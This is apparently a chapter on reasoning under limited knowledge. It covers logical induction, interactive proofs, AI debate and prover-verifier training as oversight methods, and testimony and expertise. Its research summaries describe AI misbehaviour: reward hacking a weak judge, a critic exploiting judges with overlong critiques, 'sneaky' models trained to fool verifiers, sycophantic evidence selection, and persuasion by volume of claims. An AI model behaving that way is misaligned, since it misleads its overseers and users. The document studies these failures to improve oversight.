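### Omniscience as an ideal

Pettigrew rejects logical omniscience as a demand on people but, like Smithies, accepts it for ideal agents. His argument uses Good's theorem on free information. A person should work something out if the expected improvement in their later decisions outweighs the time and effort of the reasoning. An agent that reasons without time or effort should therefore work everything out, though it may still need both to make observations. Another version of the theorem concerns accuracy instead of decisions,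 so the argument also covers logical truths with no practical use.

This makes the difference between logic and fact depend on how much effort it takes to learn each. If an agent could observe everything without effort, the same argument would imply that rationality requires it to know every fact, which Smithies denies. For people, asking someone who knows a theorem may take much less effort than proving it, so it can be irrational not to ask even when it would be reasonable not to work it out.

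### Logical induction

Pettigrew's rules let someone who has not ruled out either answer have any credence that 8051 is prime, even 0.999. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a stricter, market-based standard for credences in unproved claims.

A slow process lists theorems. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. Each day, the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 42 cents represents a credence of 0.42.

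The traders are computer programs that take the prices so far and produce orders to buy and sell each day. A trader's running time may grow only polynomially with the number of days, and its orders must change continuously as prices change. Without continuity, no price would work for the sentence "my price is below 50 cents", because a trader could profit at any price by buying the sentence below 50 cents and selling it at 50 cents or more. A continuous trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must have some price in between at which it neither buys nor sells.

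To judge a trader's success, Garrabrant and colleagues value its holdings in every world that is consistent with the theorems listed so far, where consistency means only that words such as "and" and "not" work properly. The trader exploits the prices if the values

W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ), for every day n and every world W still open on that day,

never fall below some fixed amount but rise without limit. Here Tᵢ stands for the trades of day i, including the cash paid or received.

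Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the sentence joins the list on day 100, the trader has risked at most $50. From then on, each share is certainly worth $1, and the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day forever. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. If "A or B" is a theorem, ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents cost $5 and together must be worth at least $10.

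A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) presents this as the standard for many kinds of good reasoning. It weakens the Dutch book test by counting only opponents who can compute their strategy in a reasonable time. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can produce such prices. The algorithm combines the traders into one large trader, adding more each day, and looks for prices at which the large trader has nothing to gain.

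### What the market guarantees

The price of each sentence eventually settles down. If it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. In the limit, the prices are coherent, with theorems at $1 and contradictions at $0, because a trader could also make unlimited profit from any lasting incoherence.

A logical inductor learns patterns before the proofs arrive, which is more striking than becoming certain of theorems, since a much simpler method could do that by waiting for each proof. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer and longer to run, and no general proof of this exists. For each n, the claim that its nth output is 0, 1 or 2 is quick to write down but slow to prove. If the price of the nth claim on day n kept falling below 95 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, collect the dollar and start again. So that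 price must approach $1 as n grows, however long the proofs take.

The prices are also sensible where there is no pattern to find. If no fast method can predict the distant digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows. Savage's gambler would get odds on a remote digit without having to compute the digit.

All these guarantees concern the long run. In a finite number of days, a trader can make only a finite profit, so we could replace the prices on any finite number of days with nonsense and still have a logical inductor. So the standard doesn't constrain what anyone should think about 8051 today. The algorithm is also extremely slow, with poor bounds on how soon its prices become reasonable, and it has no way to prioritize the questions that matter for a decision. Garrabrant and colleagues present it as a theoretical account and call it impractical.

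### Adding reports from outside

The simplest way to add a report is to put the claim on the list of theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest imagining the list as a database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs, so the reasoner can already learn theorems that others have proved. But this works only if the sources make no mistakes. If an adviser's false claim went on the list and its refutation was added later, no world would be consistent with the list. No trader could then make further gains, so the standard would no longer constrain the prices.

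Garrabrant and colleagues also compare their result on patterns to the relationship between Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced brilliant mathematical claims, often without proofs, and G. H. Hardy, who insisted on rigour. If a fast program produces only true claims, the prices of its new claims approach $1 as proofs of its earlier ones are found, even if the new claims have far longer proofs, so the reasoner comes to accept theorems it can't yet prove. But the result assumes that every claim in the series is true, so it doesn't cover an adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time.

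For a less reliable adviser, the list could record that the adviser made a claim without including the claim itself. A trader could then buy shares in the claims the adviser made. If the adviser had a good record and the prices didn't reflect it, the trader could keep making money, as long as it limited its bets and proofs eventually settled enough of the claims. If nobody ever proved or refuted any of them, the trader's gains would never become certain, and the prices could stay unaffected by what the adviser said.

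## Checking a claim one could not have worked out

Finding a factor of 8051 by trying the primes in order takes 23 divisions, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8051 takes one multiplication. Someone who is told these factors can check them without knowing how reliable the informant is.

The gap between the work of finding a number's prime factors and the work of checking them grows quickly with the size of the number. If a six-hundred-digit number is the product of two primes of equal length, finding them by trying the primes in order could take around 10²⁹⁷ divisions. Checking their product on paper takes about 90,000 single-digit multiplications, and a computer does it almost instantly.

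The two factors are a certificate, a piece of evidence that makes a claim quick to check. Computer scientists use certificates to define the class NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if some polynomial-time procedure can check certificates for it, accepting at least one of polynomial length whenever the answer is yes and none whenever the answer is no. Most computer scientists believe that some questions in NP take far longer to answer than their certificates take to check, but nobody has proved it.

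Sometimes only one of the two answers has a known short certificate. If the 140 beliefs of Cherniak's person are consistent, a friend can show this by pointing to one row of the truth table where all of them are true. If they are inconsistent, no single row shows it, and no known kind of certificate is short in every such case.

### Asking a stronger party random questions

An interactive proof can show that the beliefs are inconsistent. In such a proof, a verifier with little computing power questions a prover who has a great deal of it but may be lying. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but no prover can convince it of a false one, except with a small probability. The conversation about two network diagrams in an earlier section was an interactive proof.

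The verifier's questions have to be random. A prover who could predict them all could write out the whole conversation in advance, and that transcript would be an ordinary certificate.

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised a protocol around 1990, now called sum-check, that works for counting. Suppose someone believes "A or B" and "if A then C", and a prover claims that exactly four of the eight combinations of true and false make both beliefs true. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and let x, y and z stand for A, B and C. The first belief becomes x + y − xy and the second becomes 1 − x + xz. Their product

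g(x, y, z) = (x + y − xy)(1 − x + xz)

equals 1 when both beliefs are true and 0 otherwise. The prover's claim is therefore that the eight values of g add up to 4.

Both parties do all their arithmetic with remainders after division by 101, a prime. The prover first adds up g over the four combinations of y and z, leaving x open, and sends the result, 2 + x − x². The verifier adds the values of this polynomial at x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 2 + 2 = 4, as claimed. The verifier then sets x to a random number from 0 to 100, say 10. This gives −88, which leaves a remainder of 13. The prover now has to show that the four values of g with x = 10 add up to 13, and the two repeat the procedure for y and z.

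| Round | Prover sends | Verifier's check | Random choice | Value to show next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + x − x² | 2 + 2 = 4 | x = 10 | 13 |
| 2 | 21 + 72y | 21 + 93 = 114, remainder 13 | y = 3 | 35 |
| 3 | 52 + 32z | 52 + 84 = 136, remainder 35 | z = 7 | 74 |

At the end, the verifier calculates g(10, 3, 7) without help. The value is −17 × 61 = −1037, which has remainder 74, so the verifier accepts.

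Suppose the prover had lied and claimed 5. The first polynomial would have to give values at 0 and 1 that add up to 5, as 2 + 2x − x² does. At x = 10 this polynomial gives 23 instead of 13, so the prover would have another false claim to defend. The lie would go undetected only if the verifier picked 0, where both polynomials equal 2. In general, two different quadratics agree at no more than two points and two different lines at no more than one, so the probability that a lie goes undetected is at most 4/101, just under 4 per cent. With a prime near 10¹⁸, it is less than one in 10¹⁷.

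A prover can show that 140 beliefs are inconsistent by showing that the number of rows of the truth table where all of them are true is zero. With 140 variables the table has 2¹⁴⁰ rows, but the verifier needs only 140 rounds with the prover and one calculation at the end. The prover and verifier must count modulo a prime larger than 2¹⁴⁰, so that only a count of zero leaves a remainder of zero.

In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs cover all of PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. They cover nothing more, so computer scientists write the result as IP = PSPACE. PSPACE includes NP, and also questions such as which player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. The PCP theorem concerns certificates written in a special encoding. A verifier that reads just three randomly chosen bits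 of such a certificate has a fair chance of catching a false one, and can repeat the test to become more certain.

The prover in Shamir's theorem may need exponential time. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes later proofs in which the prover needs only polynomial time and the verifier even less. These proofs let someone give a long calculation to an untrusted computer and check the result.

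### Two provers who argue

The verifier in the sum-check example had to calculate g(10, 3, 7), although 10, 3 and 7 mean neither true nor false. This is easy with a formula, but a person who can judge whether a contract clause is fair has no formula to put such numbers into. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem can both fail for computations that depend on such judgments. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends efficient single-prover proofs to some of these computations, but most of the work uses two competing provers.

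In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, in which two systems debate a question and a human judge decides who wins. Suppose one debater, Alice, states the total of a ledger with a million entries, and the other, Bob, says it is wrong. Alice must then give the total of each half, and the judge checks that the two add up to her overall total. If they do, and the overall total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too. Bob picks a half that he says is wrong, and they repeat the process with that half. After twenty rounds only one entry is left, and the judge reads it. If both debaters can add, the truthful one always wins.

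Irving and his co-authors proved that a judge limited to polynomial time can answer any question in PSPACE by watching such debates, as long as both debaters have unlimited computing power and play as well as possible. Debate appeals as a method for human judges because the last step may be simple even when the question is hard. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which one AI system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. Their dispute might narrow to which version of a library is in use, and the judge can look that up without understanding the program.

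### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Bob could locate the error in the ledger because he could add up each half himself. In 2020 Beth Barnes described debates where this is impossible. For example, suppose Alice claims that a six-hundred-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A fast test can show Bob that she is wrong without revealing the factors. Alice divides the possible factors, up to the square root, into a million ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Exactly one of her million claims is false, but Bob would have to factor the number to know which. If he guesses, he will almost certainly pick a true one and lose. The judge can't reject all arguments of this form, because Alice could correctly make the same argument about a number that is prime.

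Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. The doubly-efficient debate of 2023 avoids it by requiring the debaters to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. For a computation with T steps that uses S units of memory, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T log T to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge needs time proportional to S log T and asks for a human opinion only a fixed number of times, however long the computation is. For example, a person might read the same small number of sentences from a contract whether it has ten pages or a thousand.

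The theorem assumes that the debaters know how people would judge each step, and that people could have settled the question themselves with very extensive checking. A second version allows for judgements that vary at random. Writing out every step can be a lot of work. A programmer, for example, would have to document why each part of the code works.

In the prover-estimator debate of 2025, Alice can again summarise. She breaks her claim into parts, and Bob gives each part a probability of being true. Alice must then choose a part and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. In the example with the prime, Bob can give each range a probability of 0.999999 of containing no factor. Over a million ranges, the expected number of factors is then one, so his probabilities don't support Alice's conclusion. To win, Alice would have to name a range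 where he is clearly wrong, and she can't find the factor either.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob wins on average against a dishonest Alice with computing effort comparable to hers. An honest Alice can always win, but only with a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. The argument from a million ranges is unstable, so Alice would lose with it even if the number were prime. She would need a stable argument, such as a certificate of primality. The protocol therefore rejects some true claims to avoid accepting false ones. The result also requires that the question can be repeatedly broken into parts, and that the correct answer, whether yes or no, has a proof that someone could check with enough human judgement.

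An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and corrected the error.

### Debates before weaker judges

Early experiments suggested that debate helps most when the debaters can see something the judge can't. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models argue about a story that only the debaters could read, and found that the debates helped weaker judges. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested mathematics, coding and logic questions where the judge could see everything, and found that judges who watched a debate did not consistently beat judges who answered directly. Part of the benefit in experiments like Khan's may therefore come from debaters quoting useful passages rather than from better checking.

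Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people on ten unfamiliar scientific and technical topics, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate, and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, one for each statement, with three turns each of up to 100 words. In a format called consultancy, other participants questioned a single copy that argued for one statement, which might be the false one. The experiments had five conditions and 507 participants, about half of whom began with a false belief about the general topic. Several language models also judged debates, without being told what to believe beforehand.

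| Judge | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes were statistically significant for GPT-5.2, Gemma-3-4B and the people who read debates. Those people ended only modestly above the 50 per cent that guessing would give. They also happened to start below 50 per cent, so some of their improvement may come from replacing unlucky guesses. When Carro and colleagues added a second group that had read debates, 61.3 per cent of the answers were correct. Judges were at least 85 per cent confident in only 28 per cent of their answers after the debate, and 75 per cent of those answers were correct.

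The stronger language models could already answer most of the questions correctly before the debate, so we can learn little from their results about claims they could not have worked out. Claude Sonnet 4 had more to learn when it was instructed to hold the false general belief, but its accuracy fell from 13 per cent before the debate to 8 per cent after it.

A second experiment helps explain why the results vary so much. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model answer programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and a weaker model judge whether each answer was right. In the debate condition, the same strong model also acted as a critic, which could agree or disagree with the answer. The judges' scores gave equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones.

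Compared with consultancy, the critic raised the score by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. The gain came mostly from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. For example, a critic might give an input on which a program fails, and the judge could work through the program with that input.

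In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge. The judges also checked the answers far less often once they had a critique, and treated the critic's disagreement as testimony. With only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues can't separate these explanations from general differences in ability. They also found that letting both sides reply to each other had no measurable benefit beyond the first critique.

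The critic may matter more when the judge's verdicts train the stronger model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker model, the judge, accepted its answers. Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent, then fell while the rewards kept rising, because the model was learning to write wrong answers that the judge would accept. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed there for much longer. Training on the true answers gave 77.3 per cent.

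The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs with no length limit, critiques became much longer and the critic won almost every debate, whether or not the answer was right. Kenton and colleagues had to cap critiques at 150 words, but the cap also prevents a critic from explaining a subtle error in full.

### Training models to write answers that others can check

A correct solution may be useless as evidence if nobody can follow it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model became accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually largely unintelligible. As training went on, people given 45 seconds to judge each solution took longer and made more mistakes.

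Kirchner and colleagues then trained the model in rounds together with a much smaller verifier. In each round, the verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The model was then randomly assigned a helpful or a "sneaky" role. It was rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in the helpful role and incorrect ones in the sneaky role. The next verifier trained on both kinds of solution.

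Over several rounds, the model needed more and more training to fool the verifier. People also became better and faster at judging the helpful solutions, even though the verifier used in training was only a small model. By the end, these solutions were as easy for people to judge as those from before the training, and far more of them were correct. The method worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the model's computing power. It failed when the verifier was a tenth of that size, perhaps because such a small verifier can't check the solutions. It also failed when the verifier was as large as the model.

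Training the model to write solutions that are easy to check reduced its accuracy to about 60 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for a model trained only for correctness. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) tried to avoid it by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to find the answer, and a translator then rewrites the solution so that a small verifier can check it, without changing the answer.

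In Kim and Lee's test, the solver was right 57.0 per cent of the time and the translator 56.9 per cent, while a single model trained for both aims reached 22.3 per cent. That model couldn't reason before writing its proof, however, which may explain part of the difference. Kim and Lee also didn't test whether people find the translations easier to check. A faithful translator also keeps the solver's wrong answers, so the verifier still has to catch them.

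The reasoning that models write before answering also varies in how much it helps a weaker reader. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, cut off the reasoning of 12 models at different points and had much smaller models finish the problems. The reasoning of more accurate models tended to help less, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12, but its reasoning ranked eleventh in helpfulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking was also among the most accurate, yet its reasoning helped the most.

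### Machine-checked mathematics

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and most results took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in theoretical computer science. Few people could have worked out any of these results, and experts would need a very long time to read hundreds of such papers.

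Many of the proofs have a version in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A program checks that each step of a Lean proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. Someone who trusts the program can accept a proof they could neither find nor follow, regardless of how reliable its author is or how many problems the model failed to solve.

Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean version. The rest depend on human readers for checking. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after someone found a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others.

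An earlier test shows how much can go wrong without a formal check. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems with unpublished solutions. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that the group found AI systems such as GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up when experts examined them. OpenAI thought six of its attempts were probably correct, but mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of the six. These models are older than the one behind the October manuscripts, so the failure rate may have changed a great deal.

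Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone enters Goldbach's conjecture into Lean but leaves out the word "prime". Lean will then accept a very short proof, because the statement is now only that every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers. Less obvious mistakes can come from Lean's conventions. For example, Lean treats 3 − 5 as 0 when working with whole numbers from 0 upwards.

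Reading the statement is usually much less work than reading the proof, but in advanced mathematics the statement may depend on a long chain of definitions. The error in the first version of the prover-estimator theorem came from a definition. A machine check could have shown that the proof failed under that definition, but not which definition the theorem needed.

Lean also can't check how a result was produced or how much of it is new. OpenAI says that a single agent solved nearly every problem from a single prompt. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises people to treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. OpenAI had announced ten earlier results in August, and according to Scientific American, experts who read the paper found that two of the most exciting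 ones used ideas from recent work without proper citation.

Engadget reports that OpenAI's independent advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the October results, but International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group has not endorsed them. Major results usually take months or years to review, and OpenAI made its first corrections only a day after the manuscripts became public.

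Understanding a proof takes more than knowing that it is valid. Like the carpenter with her tabletop, a mathematician who has seen only the result of a Lean check can use the theorem but can't adapt the proof or explain why the theorem holds. OpenAI also released summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the 372 families, and it plans to fund workshops and conferences where mathematicians can try to understand the major results.

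## Believing what one cannot check

A traveller who asks a stranger the way to the station can't check whether the stranger is honest or well informed, and can test the directions only by following them. Much of what people know about medicine, history and distant places also rests on statements they have accepted on someone else's word and never checked. Philosophers call such statements testimony, and they disagree about what makes accepting them reasonable.

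The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes ordinary practice with a default rule that lets a hearer, under normal conditions, accept what a speaker asserts unless the hearer has a special reason to object. Hearers have no duty to search for such reasons. The rule saves them a great deal of effort but leaves them open to lies and mistakes.

### Trust by default or on evidence

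David Hume argued in 1748 that people trust testimony because they have found that reports usually agree with the facts. Reductionists follow him and hold that trust in a speaker needs support from the hearer's own perception, memory and inference. Thomas Reid objected in 1764 that if trust came from experience, children would start out sceptical and grow more trusting, whereas they believe almost everything at first and become more careful later. Non-reductionists hold that a hearer may trust a speaker without first collecting evidence about speakers.

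Reid's observation explains how trust begins, but it doesn't show that early trust is justified. A harder problem for Hume is that people have personally checked very few reports against the facts. Most of what they know about the reliability of doctors or newspapers comes from other reports. Reductionists can answer that a hearer needs evidence only about the speaker in front of them, and usually has some. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, someone who asks for directions can often tell quickly whether the stranger is a local.

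Tyler Burge defended trust by default in 1993. He argued that an intelligible message appears to come from a rational source, and that rational sources tend to give the truth unless something interferes. On his view, hearing the words gives access to the message but is not part of the justification for believing it. So someone who hears a theorem from a mathematician can, much like the mathematician, have a justification that doesn't depend on observation. On Hume's view, by contrast, the carpenter who learned from a customer how to double a square would need evidence about the customer.

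Jennifer Lackey thinks both sides leave something out. In her view, the hearer needs some positive reason for trust, and the speaker's statement must also be reliable. She imagines someone who finds a diary that seems to have been written by an alien in English. The finder has no reason to doubt the diary but knows nothing about whether aliens tell the truth, so Lackey considers it irrational to believe what it says. A non-reductionist could reply that these are not normal conditions. In another of her examples, pupils learn about evolution from a teacher who teaches it accurately but privately rejects it.

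The two sides recommend much the same behaviour for experienced adults, because people learn which speakers and kinds of claim to doubt. The two sides differ most over inexperienced hearers, such as children, and over unfamiliar kinds of source.

### Deferring to an expert

John Hardwig argued in 1985 that it is often more rational for a limited inquirer to defer to experts than to judge alone. He pointed to a physics paper with 99 authors, which no single person could have produced because the work took too much time and too many specialities. Someone without the training couldn't assess the evidence even if the physicists explained it. If that person reached their own conclusion anyway, it would probably be cruder and less well tested than the physicists'.

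This assumes that the person can recognise an expert. In 2001 Alvin Goldman asked what a novice should do when two people who both claim expertise disagree. Suppose a question has two possible answers. One adviser is an expert who is right 90 per cent of the time, the other is an impostor who guesses, and the novice's own judgement is right 60 per cent of the time, independently of theirs. When the advisers disagree, a novice who follows one of them at random is right only half the time and would do better to judge alone. Deferring is better if the novice can pick out the expert in more than 62.5 per cent of disagreements.

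Goldman suggested that a novice judge advisers by how each side answers the other's arguments, what other experts think, and what qualifications and interests each adviser has. Most of this evidence is itself testimony, or depends on the novice's ability to judge a debate. Agreement among experts also counts for less if they copied their opinions from one another. Track records can be easier to use, because a novice can sometimes see the outcome. For example, someone who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still see whether it happens on the predicted day.

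If an adviser gets five such predictions right, a novice who began with even odds between expert and impostor should become about 95 per cent confident that the adviser is an expert. But that figure depends heavily on how the novice found the adviser. Among a thousand people who guess, about 31 will get all five right. If only one adviser in a thousand is an expert, an adviser who gets all five right has a 2 per cent chance of being an expert.

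### Advisers who make promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that learns from results alone which advisers to follow. In each round it chooses one of several options and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never learns what rewards the other options would have given. Its advisers are computer programs, and each one recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent also estimates the reward it will get.

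The agent must meet two requirements. Its estimates must not be too high on average in the long run:

(1/T) Σ (estimate − reward) ≤ 0, in the limit as the number of rounds T grows.

And if an adviser promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have grounds for rejecting those promises. It has to keep testing the adviser by doing what the adviser recommends, and the adviser's record on those tests,

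Σ (reward − promise),

must fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects the promise. The agent therefore can't play safe with low estimates, because reliable advisers would then promise more and their records would hold up. Since it can't overestimate either, it has to earn at least as much as reliable advisers promise.

Suppose the agent must repeatedly choose between a known sum x and a bet that pays 1 if a distant binary digit of π is 1, and nothing otherwise. One adviser always recommends the sure sum and promises x. This promise always holds, so the agent's estimate can fall below x only finitely many times. Another adviser always recommends the bet and promises slightly less than one half. If the agent can't predict the digits, this adviser's promises also hold on average. The agent's estimate must therefore approach at least the larger of x and one half. It can earn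 that much only by taking the bet when x is below one half and the sure sum when x is above it, which is the sensible policy for someone who can't compute the digits.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that an agent can meet both requirements by holding an auction in each round. Each adviser has an account and bids the reward it promises or its balance, whichever is lower. The agent follows the highest bidder, who pays the bid and receives the actual reward. Suppose Mira promises 0.6 and delivers it, while Theo promises 0.9 but delivers 0.3, and both start with a balance of 2. Theo wins the first three rounds with bids of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, which reduces his balance to 0.3, so Mira outbids him in the fourth.

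Each adviser also gets a small allowance in each round, which shrinks over time but whose total grows without limit. If Theo's allowance in round n is 1/n, he can outbid Mira again each time the number of rounds has grown by about a third. After a test in round 100, the next ones come around rounds 135 and 182. The agent never dismisses him for good, but the average loss from testing him falls towards zero.

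Most research on learning from expert advice uses a different standard, regret, which compares what an agent earned with what it would have earned from other choices. Oesterheld and colleagues reject this standard because those other payoffs may depend on the agent's own decision. In their example, an agent chooses between a certain payoff of 1/2 and a box that contains 1 only if the agent's program chooses the 1/2. Their agent learns to take the 1/2. It then seems to have missed a better payoff, but a predictable agent that chose the box would always find it empty.

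As with logical induction, the guarantees hold only in the long run, so the agent can't use them to decide how many times to test an adviser. Testing also means acting on the advice, which is reasonable for restaurant tips but not for a choice between two surgeons, where one bad result may be irreversible. The agent can also overlook a modest adviser whose advice is better than promised. This matters little in the theory, because some other program will give the same advice and promise more, but when the modest adviser is a human expert, there may be no one else who does so.

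The agent runs the advisers' programs itself, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that it needs somewhat more computing power than the advisers do. But the auction uses only the advisers' recommendations and promises, so the agent could keep the same records on an outside expert whose reasoning it can't follow. This method doesn't help with claims whose truth never affects a reward, such as most claims about ancient history.

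### Why a convincing argument may deserve little weight

Advisers usually give reasons as well as verdicts, and a novice may find those reasons convincing. How far this should change the novice's mind depends on how often false claims come with arguments that would seem just as good. Suppose a listener has a credence of 0.10 in a claim. True claims of this kind get such a convincing argument 95 per cent of the time, and false ones 80 per cent. By Bayes' rule, hearing the argument raises the listener's credence only to

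(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.80) ≈ 0.12

A specialist who would find such arguments convincing for only 5 per cent of false claims could raise the probability they give the claim from 0.10 to 0.68 after hearing the same argument.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, described this predicament in his 2013 essay "Epistemic Learned Helplessness". He read Immanuel Velikovsky's unorthodox histories of the ancient world and found them convincing, then found the rebuttals convincing, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He decided that his sense of being convinced was almost worthless in that field and went back to accepting the mainstream view. He also suggested that many people protect themselves from cults and quack medicine by ignoring arguments they can't refute.

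Of 1,000 claims like the one in the example, someone who follows this policy avoids believing 720 false ones that come with a convincing argument, but also misses 95 true ones that do. A person who ignored every argument would also keep whatever mistakes they started with. Alexander limits the policy mainly to unfamiliar fields known for deceptive arguments. In everyday matters, where people can often look at the facts, false claims seldom have arguments as good as those for true ones. A listener can also miss fewer truths by asking for something they can check, such as a certificate, or by hearing what an informed opponent says.

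### Evidence chosen to please

Evidence can also mislead when every item is true. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) considers someone who tells a chatbot what they believe and asks for more evidence. The chatbot tends to agree, so it picks examples that fit the belief. The user treats them as a fair sample and updates by Bayes' rule.

For example, a chatbot user thinks a machine produces either only even numbers or odd and even numbers equally often, and starts with a credence of 0.5 in each possibility. The chatbot supplies five even numbers from the machine's output. If the machine produced both kinds, a fair sample of five would be all even only 1 time in 32, so the user's credence in "only even" rises to 0.97. But the chatbot would have found five even numbers either way, so they provide no evidence. The user makes the same mistake as the bettor in an earlier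 section who ignored why one message came rather than another.

A user who suspected the chatbot of picking the numbers to please them could be misled less. If they thought there was an even chance of this, their credence would rise only to 0.66. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* finds that users who don't allow for this selection make no progress towards the truth on average, even though individual users can become more confident.

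### Persuading people with many claims

People are probably less cautious about arguments than Alexander recommends. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. In the first three, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed the policy by text, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about a neutral topic.

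| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the topics, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

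The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. These limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75 per cent for the number of accurate claims.

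Earlier research suggests the same. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), large experiments found that factual richness mattered more than model size or tailoring messages to the listener, although studies of tailoring disagree.

A long list of claims is weak evidence if the speaker could produce an equally long one for the opposite view. Listeners also could do little to filter the claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners thought their partner had lied or made things up. The experiments don't show that people ended up with worse opinions, because a policy may be good even when some of the arguments for it are false.

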